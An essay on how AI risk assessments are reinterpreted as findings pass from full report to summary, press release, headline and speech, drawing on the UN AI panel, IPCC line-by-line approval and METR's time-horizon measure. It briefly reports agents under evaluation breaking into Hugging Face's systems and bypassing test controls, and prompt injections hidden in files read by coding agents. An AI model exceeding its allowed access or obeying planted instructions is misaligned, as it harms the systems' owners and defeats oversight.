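# Protecting AI risk assessments from political and commercial reinterpretation

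## What an AI risk assessment is and who can change its meaning

An AI risk assessment is a document in which experts set out what harm an AI system could cause, how likely and severe that harm would be, and how sure they are. Other industries wrote such documents long before AI. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that broke a catastrophic reactor failure down into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined them into one estimate. AI assessors can rarely do this because, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains, nuclear engineers can specify in advance how a plant might fail, whereas a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that nobody listed. Most work on catastrophic AI risk is therefore still qualitative. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 law and the commitments that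 developers signed at the 2024 Seoul summit all call for assessments of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) but give little detail on method.

AI risk assessments are easy to distort when a finding depends on a word like "may" or "could", because an official can change its meaning by leaving that word out. This is harder to notice than rounding a published probability up or down, which anyone can catch.

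AI risk assessments come in three kinds. International scientific reports, such as the International AI Safety Report and the reports of a UN scientific panel, synthesize research on what AI can do and what harm may follow, and their main readers are government officials. Government test results are measurements of particular models by a state body, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They go to ministries, security agencies and the models' developers, and the public sometimes sees only part of them. Company disclosures give a developer's own account of its tests and safeguards, either in the system card for a new model or in a periodic risk report. Customers, investors, journalists and regulators read them.

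The three overlap because companies own much of the evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN body of 40 experts, wrote in its first report that developers largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and that government experts mostly receive the test data developers choose to share. Governments also withhold information. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that by August 2026 the White House had announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI and decided not to publish it. Outsiders who hear a result from such a framework cannot check what the test measured.

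### The path of a finding

A finding goes from evidence to the underlying report (the full technical document), then to a summary, a press release, a news story and finally a speech or an advertisement. Different people choose the wording at each step. The UN panel's July 2026 report is a good example because most of the record is public.

Researchers and developers produce the evidence, and they decide which tests to run and which results to release. The panel's passage on dangerous cyber capabilities relies on an announcement by Anthropic, the company that built the Mythos model, and on a post by engineers at Mozilla, who had used the model to find flaws in the Firefox browser. Whoever commissions an assessment also influences it before any evidence is reviewed. The General Assembly resolution that created the panel limited it to the non-military domain, so the members left out military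 AI and autonomous weapons.

The authors write the underlying report. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity and had full discretion over the content, though they endorsed a broad consensus, not every sentence. This report has the most room for caveats, which state the conditions and uncertainty around a finding. The members listed subjects on which they could not yet draw confident conclusions, including how much AI really raises the danger of deliberately created pandemics.

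In climate science, governments must agree to every line of an assessment's summary, but the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote its own. The executive summary of its *Preliminary Report* warns that AI may let novices do harm with biotechnology but leaves out the report's admission that the extent of the danger is poorly understood. Many readers read only the summary. The report's web page has the summary in all six official UN languages but the full report only in English and French.

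The panel wrote in the summary that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and effective risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents (systems that act on their own towards a goal) will not violate instructions.

Communications staff and the people they quote write the press release. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) put out a release on 1 July in which its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow. That sentence is not in the report. It is one author's reading of the report, though a fair one.

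Reporters and editors can change an assessment's meaning next. The Reuters story of the same day quoted Bengio accurately, but its opening sentence turned his remark into a warning from the panel. Newspapers that ran the story wrote their own headlines. Business Standard called it *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026). The Jerusalem Post ran the same text under a sober, correct headline, but garbled the page's title as *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*. By 7 July the trade press had gone further. *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026) presented the missing guarantee as a "startling conclusion" that the panel had reached in the report itself. These changes were avoidable. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) drew on the same press release, but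 placed Bengio's remark well down the page and attributed it to him.

Politicians and marketing departments are usually the last to restate an assessment, and they have the largest audiences and often the least contact with the report itself. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said, "my message to governments is simple: do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

Strong wording can also come from the assessors' own side. In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued a brief on an incident in which OpenAI's agents, while under evaluation, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), included the line "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" and, one paragraph later, the caveat that the brief does not predict severe loss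 of control. IBTimes UK put "unravelling" in its headline, *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026). An editor can hardly be blamed for quoting a press release, and the people who wrote it must have known that the line would be repeated more than the caveat.

### Shortening, weighing and reinterpreting

Reinterpretation happens when other people, or the authors themselves under pressure, change what readers take an assessment to mean. It includes selective quotation, rewording, withholding passages, and repeating findings in sales material without their conditions. It can happen without bad faith. The Reuters opening is a mild example, and probably nobody at Reuters intended to change the meaning.

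Two other practices look like reinterpretation but are legitimate. The first is summarizing. A minister can't be briefed on a whole technical report, and every summary leaves something out. A summary is faithful if it gives readers the same idea as the full report of what could go wrong, how likely that is and how sure the authors are. By that standard, the panel's omission of the line on pandemics is a weak spot in its summary. But the panel left the line out itself, apparently under no pressure, so this was an author's lapse rather than a reinterpretation.

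The other is policy. Scientists can estimate a risk, but they have no special authority over how much of it a country should accept in exchange for better medicine or faster growth. A minister can tell parliament that the panel thinks this could go badly wrong and that the government is going ahead because of the benefits. This leaves the assessment intact, and the minister takes responsibility for the choice. But a minister who defends the same policy by saying the panel found little to worry about has reinterpreted the assessment.

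In the launch speech, Guterres said "My message", which clearly marked what followed as a politician's advice. In a press release the same day, he attributed the urgency to the report. "Its message is clear", he said, and part of that message was that "the cost of waiting is rising". The panel had described a dilemma in which governments either decide now on thin evidence or wait and perhaps decide too late. Guterres kept only the half that supports acting quickly. Many readers will agree with that choice, so this sort of shift is easy to miss.

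### Who gains from a smaller or a larger risk

Governments often want a risk to look small. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) noted that the geopolitical benefits of AI may discourage states from regulating it, and that national competitiveness was already being used as an argument against regulation. They expected that any international expert commission on frontier AI would have to fight the politicisation of its work. But an alarming assessment also helps an agency win a budget, and helps a government defend export controls or keep a technology to itself.

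Companies also have reasons both to play down a risk and to play it up. A large risk brings regulators, lawsuits and nervous customers. It can also be good publicity, because a dangerous model is presumably a powerful one, and rules that target extreme dangers may burden smaller rivals more than a company that can afford to comply. The panel reported that Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that specialists regard as among the most secure. That finding is a warning in an assessment, but a sales team could use the same sentence to advertise the model.

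The hosts of an assessment also have interests of their own. The UN panel has a mandate to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", yet its members described a UN-based platform as a promising home for talks between developers, governments and scientists. They may well be right, but a government that distrusts the UN will notice that the suggestion comes from a UN panel.

All this means that a safeguard built only to stop people from playing risks down would miss a good part of the problem.

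### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

An assessment can reach its readers undistorted and still change nothing. The standard explanation comes from research on environmental policy. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), followed by the journal article *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), argued that information influences decisions when its audience sees it as credible, relevant and legitimate at the same time. People find information credible if they think it meets scientific and technical standards. It is relevant (the paper's word is "salient") if it bears on a choice they face and arrives in time for it. It is legitimate if they regard the process behind it as unbiased and fair to their interests and views.

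All three are judgements by an audience, so the same document can do well with one group and badly with another. Cash and colleagues give the example of a state's assessment of an aquifer. State officials trust it because the state has good geologists, who had the work peer-reviewed. The landowners above the aquifer think those geologists don't understand local conditions. Most people cannot check the science, so they judge credibility by the process, the participants and the organisation's record. Visible interference does so much damage because readers who learn that an interested party edited the summary lose the only evidence of quality they had.

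Falling short on one count is enough to make an assessment fail. The Global Biodiversity Assessment was a serious scientific effort, but its main intended audience, the parties to the biodiversity convention, largely ignored it because they had little interest in the questions it answered. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, had a legitimacy problem in its early years, when participants from developing countries objected that too few of their scientists were involved.

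Making an assessment more relevant, credible or legitimate often weakens it in one of the other two respects. If assessors let officials help choose the questions, the answers become more relevant, but critics can complain that politics has tainted the science. Isolating the scientists protects credibility, though they may then spend two years on something no official asked about. Wider membership usually helps legitimacy but sometimes makes the report vaguer. *Achieving Conservation Science that Bridges the Knowledge–Action Boundary* describes a similar problem in conservation, where researchers simplify a question until it suits rigorous methods, and land managers get a sound answer to a question simpler than theirs, in technical prose they cannot follow. But bringing scientists from poorer countries into an assessment can improve the evidence, the choice of questions and the fairness of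 the process together.

The trade-off is sharper for AI because officials want answers within months. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* describes a proposal in which the UN would run a slower process to build consensus among governments, while a separate expert body would publish more often on extreme risks. The UN panel has since tried to work quickly too, releasing the September brief as an "advance unedited version" so that world leaders would have it during their week in New York. The press release shows signs of haste, repeating a long sentence in one member's quotation.

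This framework is more useful for listing the ways an assessment can fail than for predicting whether one will. Cash and colleagues built it from a literature review, workshops with practitioners and four sets of cases: water management on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, international agricultural research and North Atlantic fisheries. Some of the comparisons are persuasive. In southwest Nebraska, a local water district and a county adviser brought farmers and government scientists together over many years, and they produced an aquifer model that they could all use. Several Texas districts without such links wanted to limit pumping in the late 1990s but lacked the evidence to convince their own members. However, the paper claims that there are thresholds for credibility and legitimacy without giving any way to measure them, so one can always explain an ignored assessment in hindsight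 by finding a quality it lacked. The cases also include nothing like a frontier AI developer, which owns the evidence and could gain or lose billions of dollars depending on the conclusion.

Cash and colleagues note that opponents of an assessment will play up its uncertainties and disagreements to attack its credibility. Authors who carefully report these therefore give their critics material, and a body under attack will be somewhat tempted to write fewer caveats.

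### How to tell whether a safeguard worked

Many fields have tried to protect their assessments with rules on who may edit a text, who may dismiss an expert, or who must publish a correction. Three tests are useful for judging these rules in any field, including AI.

Comparing the draft with the published text, or the underlying report with its summary, often shows whether the authors' wording survived. Only changes the authors did not want count, since they are free to improve their own sentences. Surviving wording does not prove that the finding was correct, because a safeguard on wording protects mistakes as well as accurate findings.

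*Did people who disliked the findings still accept them?* A government or company that accepts the assessment's facts while arguing against the obvious policy response is much better evidence than praise from people who already agreed.

*Did the body keep working after a change of government or owner?* Many arrangements look secure while the people in charge are sympathetic, and only a change of leadership shows whether the protections are binding or voluntary. For AI there is little evidence yet. The members of the UN panel wrote that its scientific character should make its findings "resilient to political cycles", but the General Assembly created the panel only in August 2025.

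Passing one of these tests can make a safeguard do worse on another. Governments that can amend a summary line by line are more likely to stand by it afterwards, but their amendments may weaken the wording. An agency can outlast a hostile minister by publishing nothing the minister would dislike. So when an assessment body is widely accepted or has lasted a long time, its drafts are worth checking to see how the wording changed.

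## How a finding changes between the full report and the headline

Shortening a risk assessment can mislead readers even when every remaining sentence is accurate, because the cuts can change how severe the danger seems or how sure the experts seem. The best evidence on how this happens comes from climate science, where the IPCC has published long and short versions of its findings since 1990, so anyone can compare them.

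### Six ways the meaning changes

The simplest way to change a finding is to report only one end of a range. In July 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described attacks in which outsiders hide harmful instructions in files that popular AI coding agents read, and put the success rate at "up to 84%". That figure tells readers the worst result but not the usual one. Shifting the emphasis toward the worse end of what the source reports is called a severity shift. A vendor could describe the same tests by their lowest rate and be just as accurate.

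People who shorten a report also drop its confidence levels, a loss known as uncertainty compression. IPCC authors use "likely" for a probability above 66%, "very likely" for one above 90% and "virtually certain" for 99% or more. They also rate their confidence in a finding on five steps from very low to very high, based on the evidence and how far experts agree. How much a reader loses depends on the label. LSE's *The Daily Mail is still promoting climate change denial* quotes an IPCC statement, made with "high confidence", that deep cuts in emissions would discernibly slow warming within around two decades. A newspaper that leaves out "high confidence" does little harm, but leaving out "low confidence" would present a tentative idea as a finding.

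Headlines can also drop the conditions attached to a finding. In 2018 the IPCC reported that global emissions had to fall 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 if the world was to avoid passing 1.5 °C of warming. Painter, Marshall and Leitzell (2024), in *Communicating climate futures*, describe how journalists turned 2030 into a deadline for action, and how politicians and groups such as Extinction Rebellion adopted the "12-year deadline" as a rallying cry. This left out the condition that the date applied only to staying below 1.5 °C, and some IPCC authors objected. *Communications* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC, uses the episode as its case study of how campaigners take over a scientific paragraph for political ends.

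A finding can change meaning when a headline leaves out the sentence that follows it. The UN panel reported that US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had seen a relative fall in employment of roughly 15%, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel used the contrast to make the point that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That point is lost if a trade union quotes only the American figure or a software company quotes only the Danish one.

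Replacing a term can do as much damage as cutting one. Climate scientists distinguish a projection, which is what would happen if certain conditions held, from a prediction, which is what will happen. Painter and colleagues read 252 news articles about the IPCC's 2021 and 2022 reports and found that journalists mostly chose words like "projections" and "pathways", though some wrote "predictions" or "forecasts". Politicians can be less careful. When climate scientists made a routine revision in 2026, moving away from their most extreme warming scenario, President Trump claimed that the IPCC had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!", according to Media Matters' *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision*. Media Matters is a partisan watchdog, but the quotation is easy to check.

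Finally, an official can delay or withhold a finding, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology did with a report on testing AI systems. Even if the wording doesn't change, a short delay can make an AI finding out of date. The UN panel cites an estimate that the length of software tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, a measurement published six months late would be about half the current figure.

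### Measuring the shift in climate reports

Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026) tried to measure whether IPCC summaries exaggerate, a question people had argued about for years using examples. Their paper, *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, covers all six IPCC assessments, from 1990 to 2023, and follows claims through two steps. First, the IPCC's lead authors and member governments, who must approve every line, turn a Technical Summary into the much shorter summary for policymakers. Then newspapers report on that summary; the study used coverage from ten major US and UK outlets. The researchers matched claims in each document with the corresponding claims in the next, which produced about 114,000 pairs.

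Three language models (GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) then scored every pair on severity shift, uncertainty compression and whether the later text favoured the results of particular emissions scenarios. Pielke, a long-standing critic of the IPCC, welcomed the result, but his *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* explains the scoring clearly and notes that the work was preliminary, as it was still a preprint and its data files were not yet public.

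Severity shift has five possible scores, from −2 to +2. The paper illustrates them with sea-level rise, which the sixth assessment put at 0.28 to 1.01 metres by 2100. On a scale like this, a summary that gave both ends equal weight would score 0. One that gave the range but emphasised the upper figure would score about +1, and one that mentioned only the upper figure would score about +2. Summaries that leaned toward the lower figure would score below 0.

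Galiani and colleagues averaged these scores and expressed them as a share of the largest possible upward shift. Between the Technical Summary and the summary for policymakers, the shift ranged from 4% to 13% across assessments, with the peak in the fourth, published in 2007. Newspapers added a further 5% to 9% to the shift already in the summary. If the maximum score is +2, a 13% shift is an average of 0.26, equivalent to about a quarter of the claims moving up one step and the rest staying the same. At 4%, about one claim in twelve would move. The bias is small, but it is upward in all six assessments.

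Uncertainty compression also occurred, but to a lesser extent, and the choice of worst-case scenarios explained almost none of the shift. Left- and right-leaning outlets behaved alike. The direction of the result stayed the same when the researchers dropped The Guardian, which amplified the most, and then the Wall Street Journal, which toned findings down the most. This is consistent with Painter and colleagues, who found very few doomsday stories in their 252 articles, since coverage can lean toward the severe end without being apocalyptic.

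The shifted claims stayed inside the ranges that the IPCC accepts. A fact-checker could compare every figure in a summary with the Technical Summary, find no errors, and still miss the change, because it lies in which figures the writers chose to emphasise. Anyone checking a summary of an AI risk assessment would have the same problem.

Model scoring cannot show who shifted the emphasis, because the study compares the full report with the final summary and not with the authors' drafts or the governments' amendments made in between. It also cannot show whether the shift was wrong. An official planning flood defences needs to know about the one-metre figure more than the 28-centimetre one, so a summary that emphasises the higher figure may be appropriate.

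It is uncertain how well language models judge such shifts. All three models found a shift in the same direction, though Gemini gave lower scores than the other two. But models learn from much of the same text and could share a bias, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent people. *ClimateX* (2023) asked earlier models to judge how much confidence experts had assigned to sentences from IPCC reports. The best model got fewer than half right, and the models tended to be overconfident about findings that the experts had rated low or medium. Those models are now old, and comparing two texts is easier than guessing the confidence behind one sentence, so these results are only a reason for caution. Only a test with ordinary readers could show whether they notice a shift that a model scores as +1.

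Pielke has a more specific objection, which looks right. The range from 0.28 to 1.01 metres spans several emissions scenarios, rather than the likely outcomes of one. The low end assumes sharp emissions cuts, and the high end assumes far more fossil fuel use. A writer who quotes only the one-metre figure has therefore also chosen a scenario, even if the models classified the choice as a severity shift. The finding that scenario selection hardly matters may partly reflect how the researchers divided the categories.

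### Do climate scientists understate?

In *Climate Change Prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) came to what looks like the opposite conclusion. They compared past projections with what later happened and argued that climate scientists had more often been too cautious than too alarming, a tendency they called "erring on the side of least drama". In their account, scientists don't set out to mislead. They value restraint and dispassion, so they ask for stronger evidence before publishing a dramatic result than a dull one, and they worry about looking alarmist.

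Other evidence also suggests that IPCC assessments are conservative. The IPCC raised its sea-level projections for 2100 again in 2021, as RealClimate's *Sea level in the IPCC 6th assessment report (AR6)* (2021) pointed out. Herrando-Pérez (2019) counted the confidence and likelihood terms in the physical science volume of the fifth assessment and judged the language remarkably conservative, with an average confidence of only "medium". The LSE article adds a political reason. Governments, including those of major fossil fuel producers, vet every word of the summary, and some of them had statements removed or altered.

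Pielke thinks the new study refutes Brysse and colleagues, but it doesn't, because the two papers make different comparisons. Brysse and colleagues compared assessments with what happened, while Galiani and colleagues compared a summary with the longer document behind it. If a report's technical range is too low, its summary can stress the top of that range and still underestimate what happens. The 2007 assessment, which both camps can cite, may be an example. It had the largest upward shift of the six, but its main range for sea-level rise, 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, excluded rapid changes in the flow of the ice sheets because the models could not yet handle them.

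The two papers conflict over how far caution reaches. The summaries lean high, but they should lean low if professional restraint governed every stage. Scientists are probably cautious about what counts as a finding, while scientists and officials together are less cautious about which findings to put up front. An AI assessment could easily be too cautious about the first and not cautious enough about the second.

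### What readers take from the words

These changes would matter little if readers corrected for them. *Impact of Spin in the Interpretation of Results of Abstracts of Randomized Controlled Trials in the Field of Cancer* (Boutron, Altman and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of whether experts do. The team took 30 abstracts of cancer trials whose main result was not statistically significant but whose conclusions contained spin, meaning wording that makes a treatment look better than the trial showed. They wrote a second version of each abstract without the spin. They then gave 300 clinicians one abstract each, half with spin and half without, and asked them to rate how beneficial the treatment would be on a scale from 0 to 10.

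The clinicians who read the spun version gave an average rating of 3.6, against 2.9 for the others. They also rated the trials as less rigorous, so they had noticed something wrong, but the wording still influenced them. The effect is modest, but these were trained readers who could see the results. When Boutron and colleagues ran similar trials in 2019 with patients and caregivers reading health news, spin raised the ratings by about two points on the same scale.

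Readers can misjudge how likely a finding is even when its caveats are kept. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave volunteers sentences from the IPCC's 2007 assessment and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They read "very likely" as weaker than 90%, and "very unlikely" as more probable than the official definition. Providing a table of definitions did not fix this. Budescu and colleagues (2014) repeated the work with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages and found the same pattern. Putting the number next to the word in the sentence brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

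A summary can keep every official term and still understate a probable danger. The terms can also damage trust in the people who use them. Gilliver (2025) reported for Euronews that, in a University of Essex study of more than 4,000 UK residents, some IPCC terms, particularly negative ones such as "unlikely", made people think that scientists were "divided" or that the predictions were "extreme or implausible". Numbers in the text seem better, but AI risk assessors mostly have none to give.

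Many people now get their summary from a language model. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) checked whether 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten models claimed more than their sources. A typical error is to turn a past-tense result about the patients in one trial into a statement about patients in general. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of an overbroad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts, and asking the models to be accurate did not fix the problem. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages may well be out of date. But an official who asks a chatbot to condense a long assessment still adds a step at which conditions can be lost, and that step has no named author to complain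 to.

### One AI finding, sentence by sentence

The most quoted measurement of AI progress shows several of these changes at once. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on software tasks and then checks which of the tasks an AI agent can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined an agent's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with 50% success. They fitted a curve to each agent's results:

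$$p = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot\beta\big)$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *β* sets how steeply the chance of success changes with task length. σ turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half. The 50% is therefore part of the definition, and a horizon is undefined without a success rate.

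The number also depends on how METR measured it. The 170 tasks came from software engineering and AI research, and a computer could score all of them. The people METR timed were experts but new to the particular project. When METR gave some of its own past coding jobs to contractors, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The agents did worse on "messier" tasks. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, but requiring 80% success made the models' horizons four to six times shorter. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues forecast that *if* the results carried over to real software work, AI would within five years automate many software tasks that take people a month.

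METR (2026) acknowledged the limits, explaining that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with almost no errors in the tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* goes further, calling the tasks contrived and the human sample exceedingly small and biased.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states on an opening page of key developments that AI agents "can now reliably complete some tasks" that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The half-hour figure is the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, so "reliably" here means failing one time in five. This was the cautious choice, since the figure for a 50% success rate was just over two hours. The first chapter gives both rates, lists what the benchmark leaves out and warns that 80%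 probably falls short of what many professional settings need. A minister who reads only the opening page sees "reliably" without these qualifications.

In one passage, Bengio and colleagues also wrote that the "complexity" of the tasks was doubling, though METR had measured their length. The two differ because a long task can be simple and tedious, and a short one can be too hard for an expert.

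BISI, a think tank, then shortened the report for its own readers. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* says AI systems can "autonomously complete" software tasks that require "multiple hours" of a programmer's time. It replaces the half-hour with several hours, drops the word "some" and gives no success rate. The claim has a basis, since agents could complete tasks of just over two hours about half the time, but a reader would think it meant something much stronger.

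The UN panel used the measure in its executive summary, attributing to "one study" the finding that the length of "certain software tasks" that agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months. This wording is careful, since it gives the range and the kind of task and hints that the evidence is a single source. But the panel then writes that, if the rate of improvement continues, agents "will soon complete" tasks that take programmers days or weeks. The caption to its chart of METR's data describes the measure as the complexity of tasks that an agent can complete "autonomously". Neither the summary nor the caption gives a success rate, so readers aren't told that the agent fails half the time at the task length on the chart.

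| Text | Length or trend | Success rate | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, abstract | about 110 minutes, doubling every seven months | 50% | software and AI research |
| Bengio and colleagues, key developments | about half an hour | "reliably" | coding, "some tasks" |
| Bengio and colleagues, chapter 1 | just over two hours; 25 to 30 minutes | 50%; 80% | well-specified software tasks |
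| BISI | "multiple hours" | missing | software engineering |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, executive summary | doubling every four to seven months | missing | "certain software tasks" |

The trend has held up, and if anything METR's first estimate was too slow. *The Customer Is the Builder*, an October 2026 paper on coding agents, compared the eight later frontier models with the earlier trend and found all of them above it, typically by a factor of 3.6. It also projected that agents would reach work-week tasks around December 2026. That is close to the UN panel's "soon", but the paper states the 50% rate alongside the forecast, limits it to benchmark tasks, and explains that a work-week is the time a person would need, not how long an agent would run.

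Some news coverage made the finding's limits clear. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) explains that the tasks behind METR's chart are limited to programming and AI research, and that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI could displace or how likely a takeover is. It also reports that enthusiasts cited the chart as proof that machines would soon do most of what a skilled person can, people worried about AI safety cited it as a sign of catastrophe, and chief executives changed their strategies because of it. Earlier, Marcus complained in *The latest AI scaling graph* that social media posts about METR's paper had dropped the word "software" and applied the finding to tasks in general. Thompson recounts that Sydney Von Arx, who co-wrote the paper, warned that people were "reading too much into the graph".

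Lack of space doesn't justify leaving out the success rate. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose staff also provide the secretariat for Bengio's report, includes it in one bullet point that is shorter than the sentence containing "reliably". According to that bullet point, models can complete hour-long software tasks with over 40% success, up from under 5% in late 2023.

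## Line-by-line approval by governments: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

Galiani and colleagues could not tell whether scientists or officials caused the slight lean toward the severe end in IPCC summaries. Both influence the text, because governments must agree to every sentence. Few assessment bodies give officials this much power over wording, and the international AI panels have rejected the model. Governments have used line-by-line approval since 1990, so there is plenty of evidence of what they do with it.

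### How governments approve a summary

After finishing the underlying report, the authors send every government a draft of the summary, and officials reply with written comments. The authors then spend weeks or months revising the draft. *The Politics of Approval*, a book chapter drawing on interviews with participants, describes a drafting team with two authors from most chapters of the report. It adds that delegates often get the final draft only a day, or even an hour, before the last stage opens.

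That stage is a plenary session that lasts several days and sometimes runs through the night. The IPCC has three working groups, on physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation (cutting emissions). The scientists who co-chair a group take delegates through its summary one sentence at a time. When a delegate objects, the authors explain the evidence and propose other wording. A sentence passes only by consensus, so one determined government can hold it up.

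An IPCC fact sheet distinguishes three levels of endorsement. *Approval* is line by line and applies to summaries for policymakers. *Adoption* is section by section and applies to the synthesis report, which combines the findings of the three working groups. *Acceptance* applies to the full underlying report and means that governments consider it a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of its subject, though they have not discussed it line by line. A government can therefore get a finding removed from the summary but not from the full report.

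The authors can refuse wording that the underlying report does not support. According to *The Politics of Approval*, this limits what delegates can rewrite, but sentences still become vaguer or disappear. This happens because the authors cannot keep a supported sentence in if a government refuses to accept it.

The early sessions were more contentious. In 1990 the US delegation wanted more emphasis on uncertainty, and the Soviet delegation wanted caveats and a mention of possible benefits to farming. Lobbyists for oil and coal companies and environmental groups could suggest wording from the floor. The meeting on the first overall synthesis ended at four in the morning, a day late, with delegates on the podium shouting at each other. The rules that governments agreed afterwards asked for consensus, but where that proved impossible, the session was to explain the differing views and, on request,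 record them. In the disputes described below, delegates deleted the disputed passages instead.

### What changes before and during the plenary

Arguments about these sessions used to rest mostly on anecdotes. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared drafts with published texts for all eight summaries in the fourth and fifth assessments, completed in 2007 and 2014. Every summary grew by 17% to 53% after governments saw the first draft. In the fifth assessment, the average length rose from about 8,300 words to 10,500.

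For one of the eight, the 2014 summary on impacts, the team counted all 886 changes. The authors made 598 of them before the plenary, largely in response to the written comments, and the other 288 came during it. The plenary changes were generally longer and accounted for 46% of the added length.

Mach and colleagues then classified each change by up to two purposes. Before the plenary, clarity, scientific rigour and explanation made up half of the purposes. Policy relevance rose from 6% of purposes before the plenary to 15% during it, and comprehensiveness, which often meant adding an example that a government wanted, rose from 8% to 15%. Emphasis and balance rose from 12% to 17%, while scientific rigour fell from 18% to 10%.

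Those last changes matter most here, because a severity shift is a change of emphasis. So do changes in how far the text qualifies a finding, which made up about 6% of the plenary purposes. However, the published totals count softened and sharpened sentences together, so the study does not settle who caused the lean that Galiani and colleagues measured. It does show that the scientists did most of the rewriting.

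These results warrant caution, partly because the researchers had helped run the process they studied. Christopher Field co-chaired the working group behind the impacts summary, and Katharine Mach and Michael Mastrandrea worked in its support unit. They sorted the changes using their "deep familiarity" with the reasons for each one. Outsiders could hardly have done this, but insiders may remember a change as a clarification when a delegate on the losing side remembers it as a dilution. The count also gives a lost caveat the same weight as a reworded heading.

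The impacts session was also fairly smooth. Over the whole revision, that summary lost about 12 words for every 100 it gained, compared with 33 for the 2014 summary on mitigation. Mach and colleagues did not sort the mitigation changes by purpose, so the detailed figures come from one of the easier cases.

### Berlin, April 2014

Governments met in Berlin to approve the mitigation summary in April 2014, about twenty months before they were due to conclude a new climate agreement in Paris. The draft contained figures that sorted emissions by region and by income group. Under the existing treaties, only developed countries had binding targets, and the income figures showed how much of the recent growth in emissions came from upper-middle-income countries such as China. Delegates could see how their opponents would use such figures in the treaty talks. They failed to agree, and three figures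 and ten figure panels were removed from the summary.

The section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had co-led the underlying chapter, was in the small group that negotiated it, and afterwards published his letter of complaint to the working group's co-chairs. He wrote that delegates would approve the section only after removing anything that made any one government uncomfortable. He reported that some of his fellow authors thought the result should be called a summary by policymakers rather than for them. Stavins objected that the IPCC had given treaty negotiators a scientific task in which they had a conflict of interest, but he did not accuse them of bad faith, since their job was to protect their countries' negotiating positions.

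John Broome, an Oxford philosopher and another of the authors, also wrote about that week, describing how delegates and authors bargained over individual sentences on ethics. The section introducing mitigation and its ethical side fared better, growing from 911 words to 1,027.

Governments accepted the full report at the same session, and it still contains the material deleted from the summary for policymakers. The income-group figures are in its technical summary, and Stavins's findings are in his chapter. But most officials never open the full report.

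Berlin was unusual. Mach and colleagues picked out the most politically sensitive passages in the fifth assessment and found that most of them had grown:

| Passage | Words in the draft | Words in the final summary | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed temperature rise | 132 | 217 | +64% |
| The "hiatus", an apparent slowdown in warming | 54 | 128 | +137% |
| Cumulative emissions | 145 | 275 | +90% |
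| Global economic impacts | 113 | 259 | +129% |
| Box on the climate convention's goal (impacts summary) | 445 | 593 | +33% |
| Box on the climate convention's goal (synthesis summary) | 156 | 0 | deleted |
| International cooperation | 677 | 233 | −66% |

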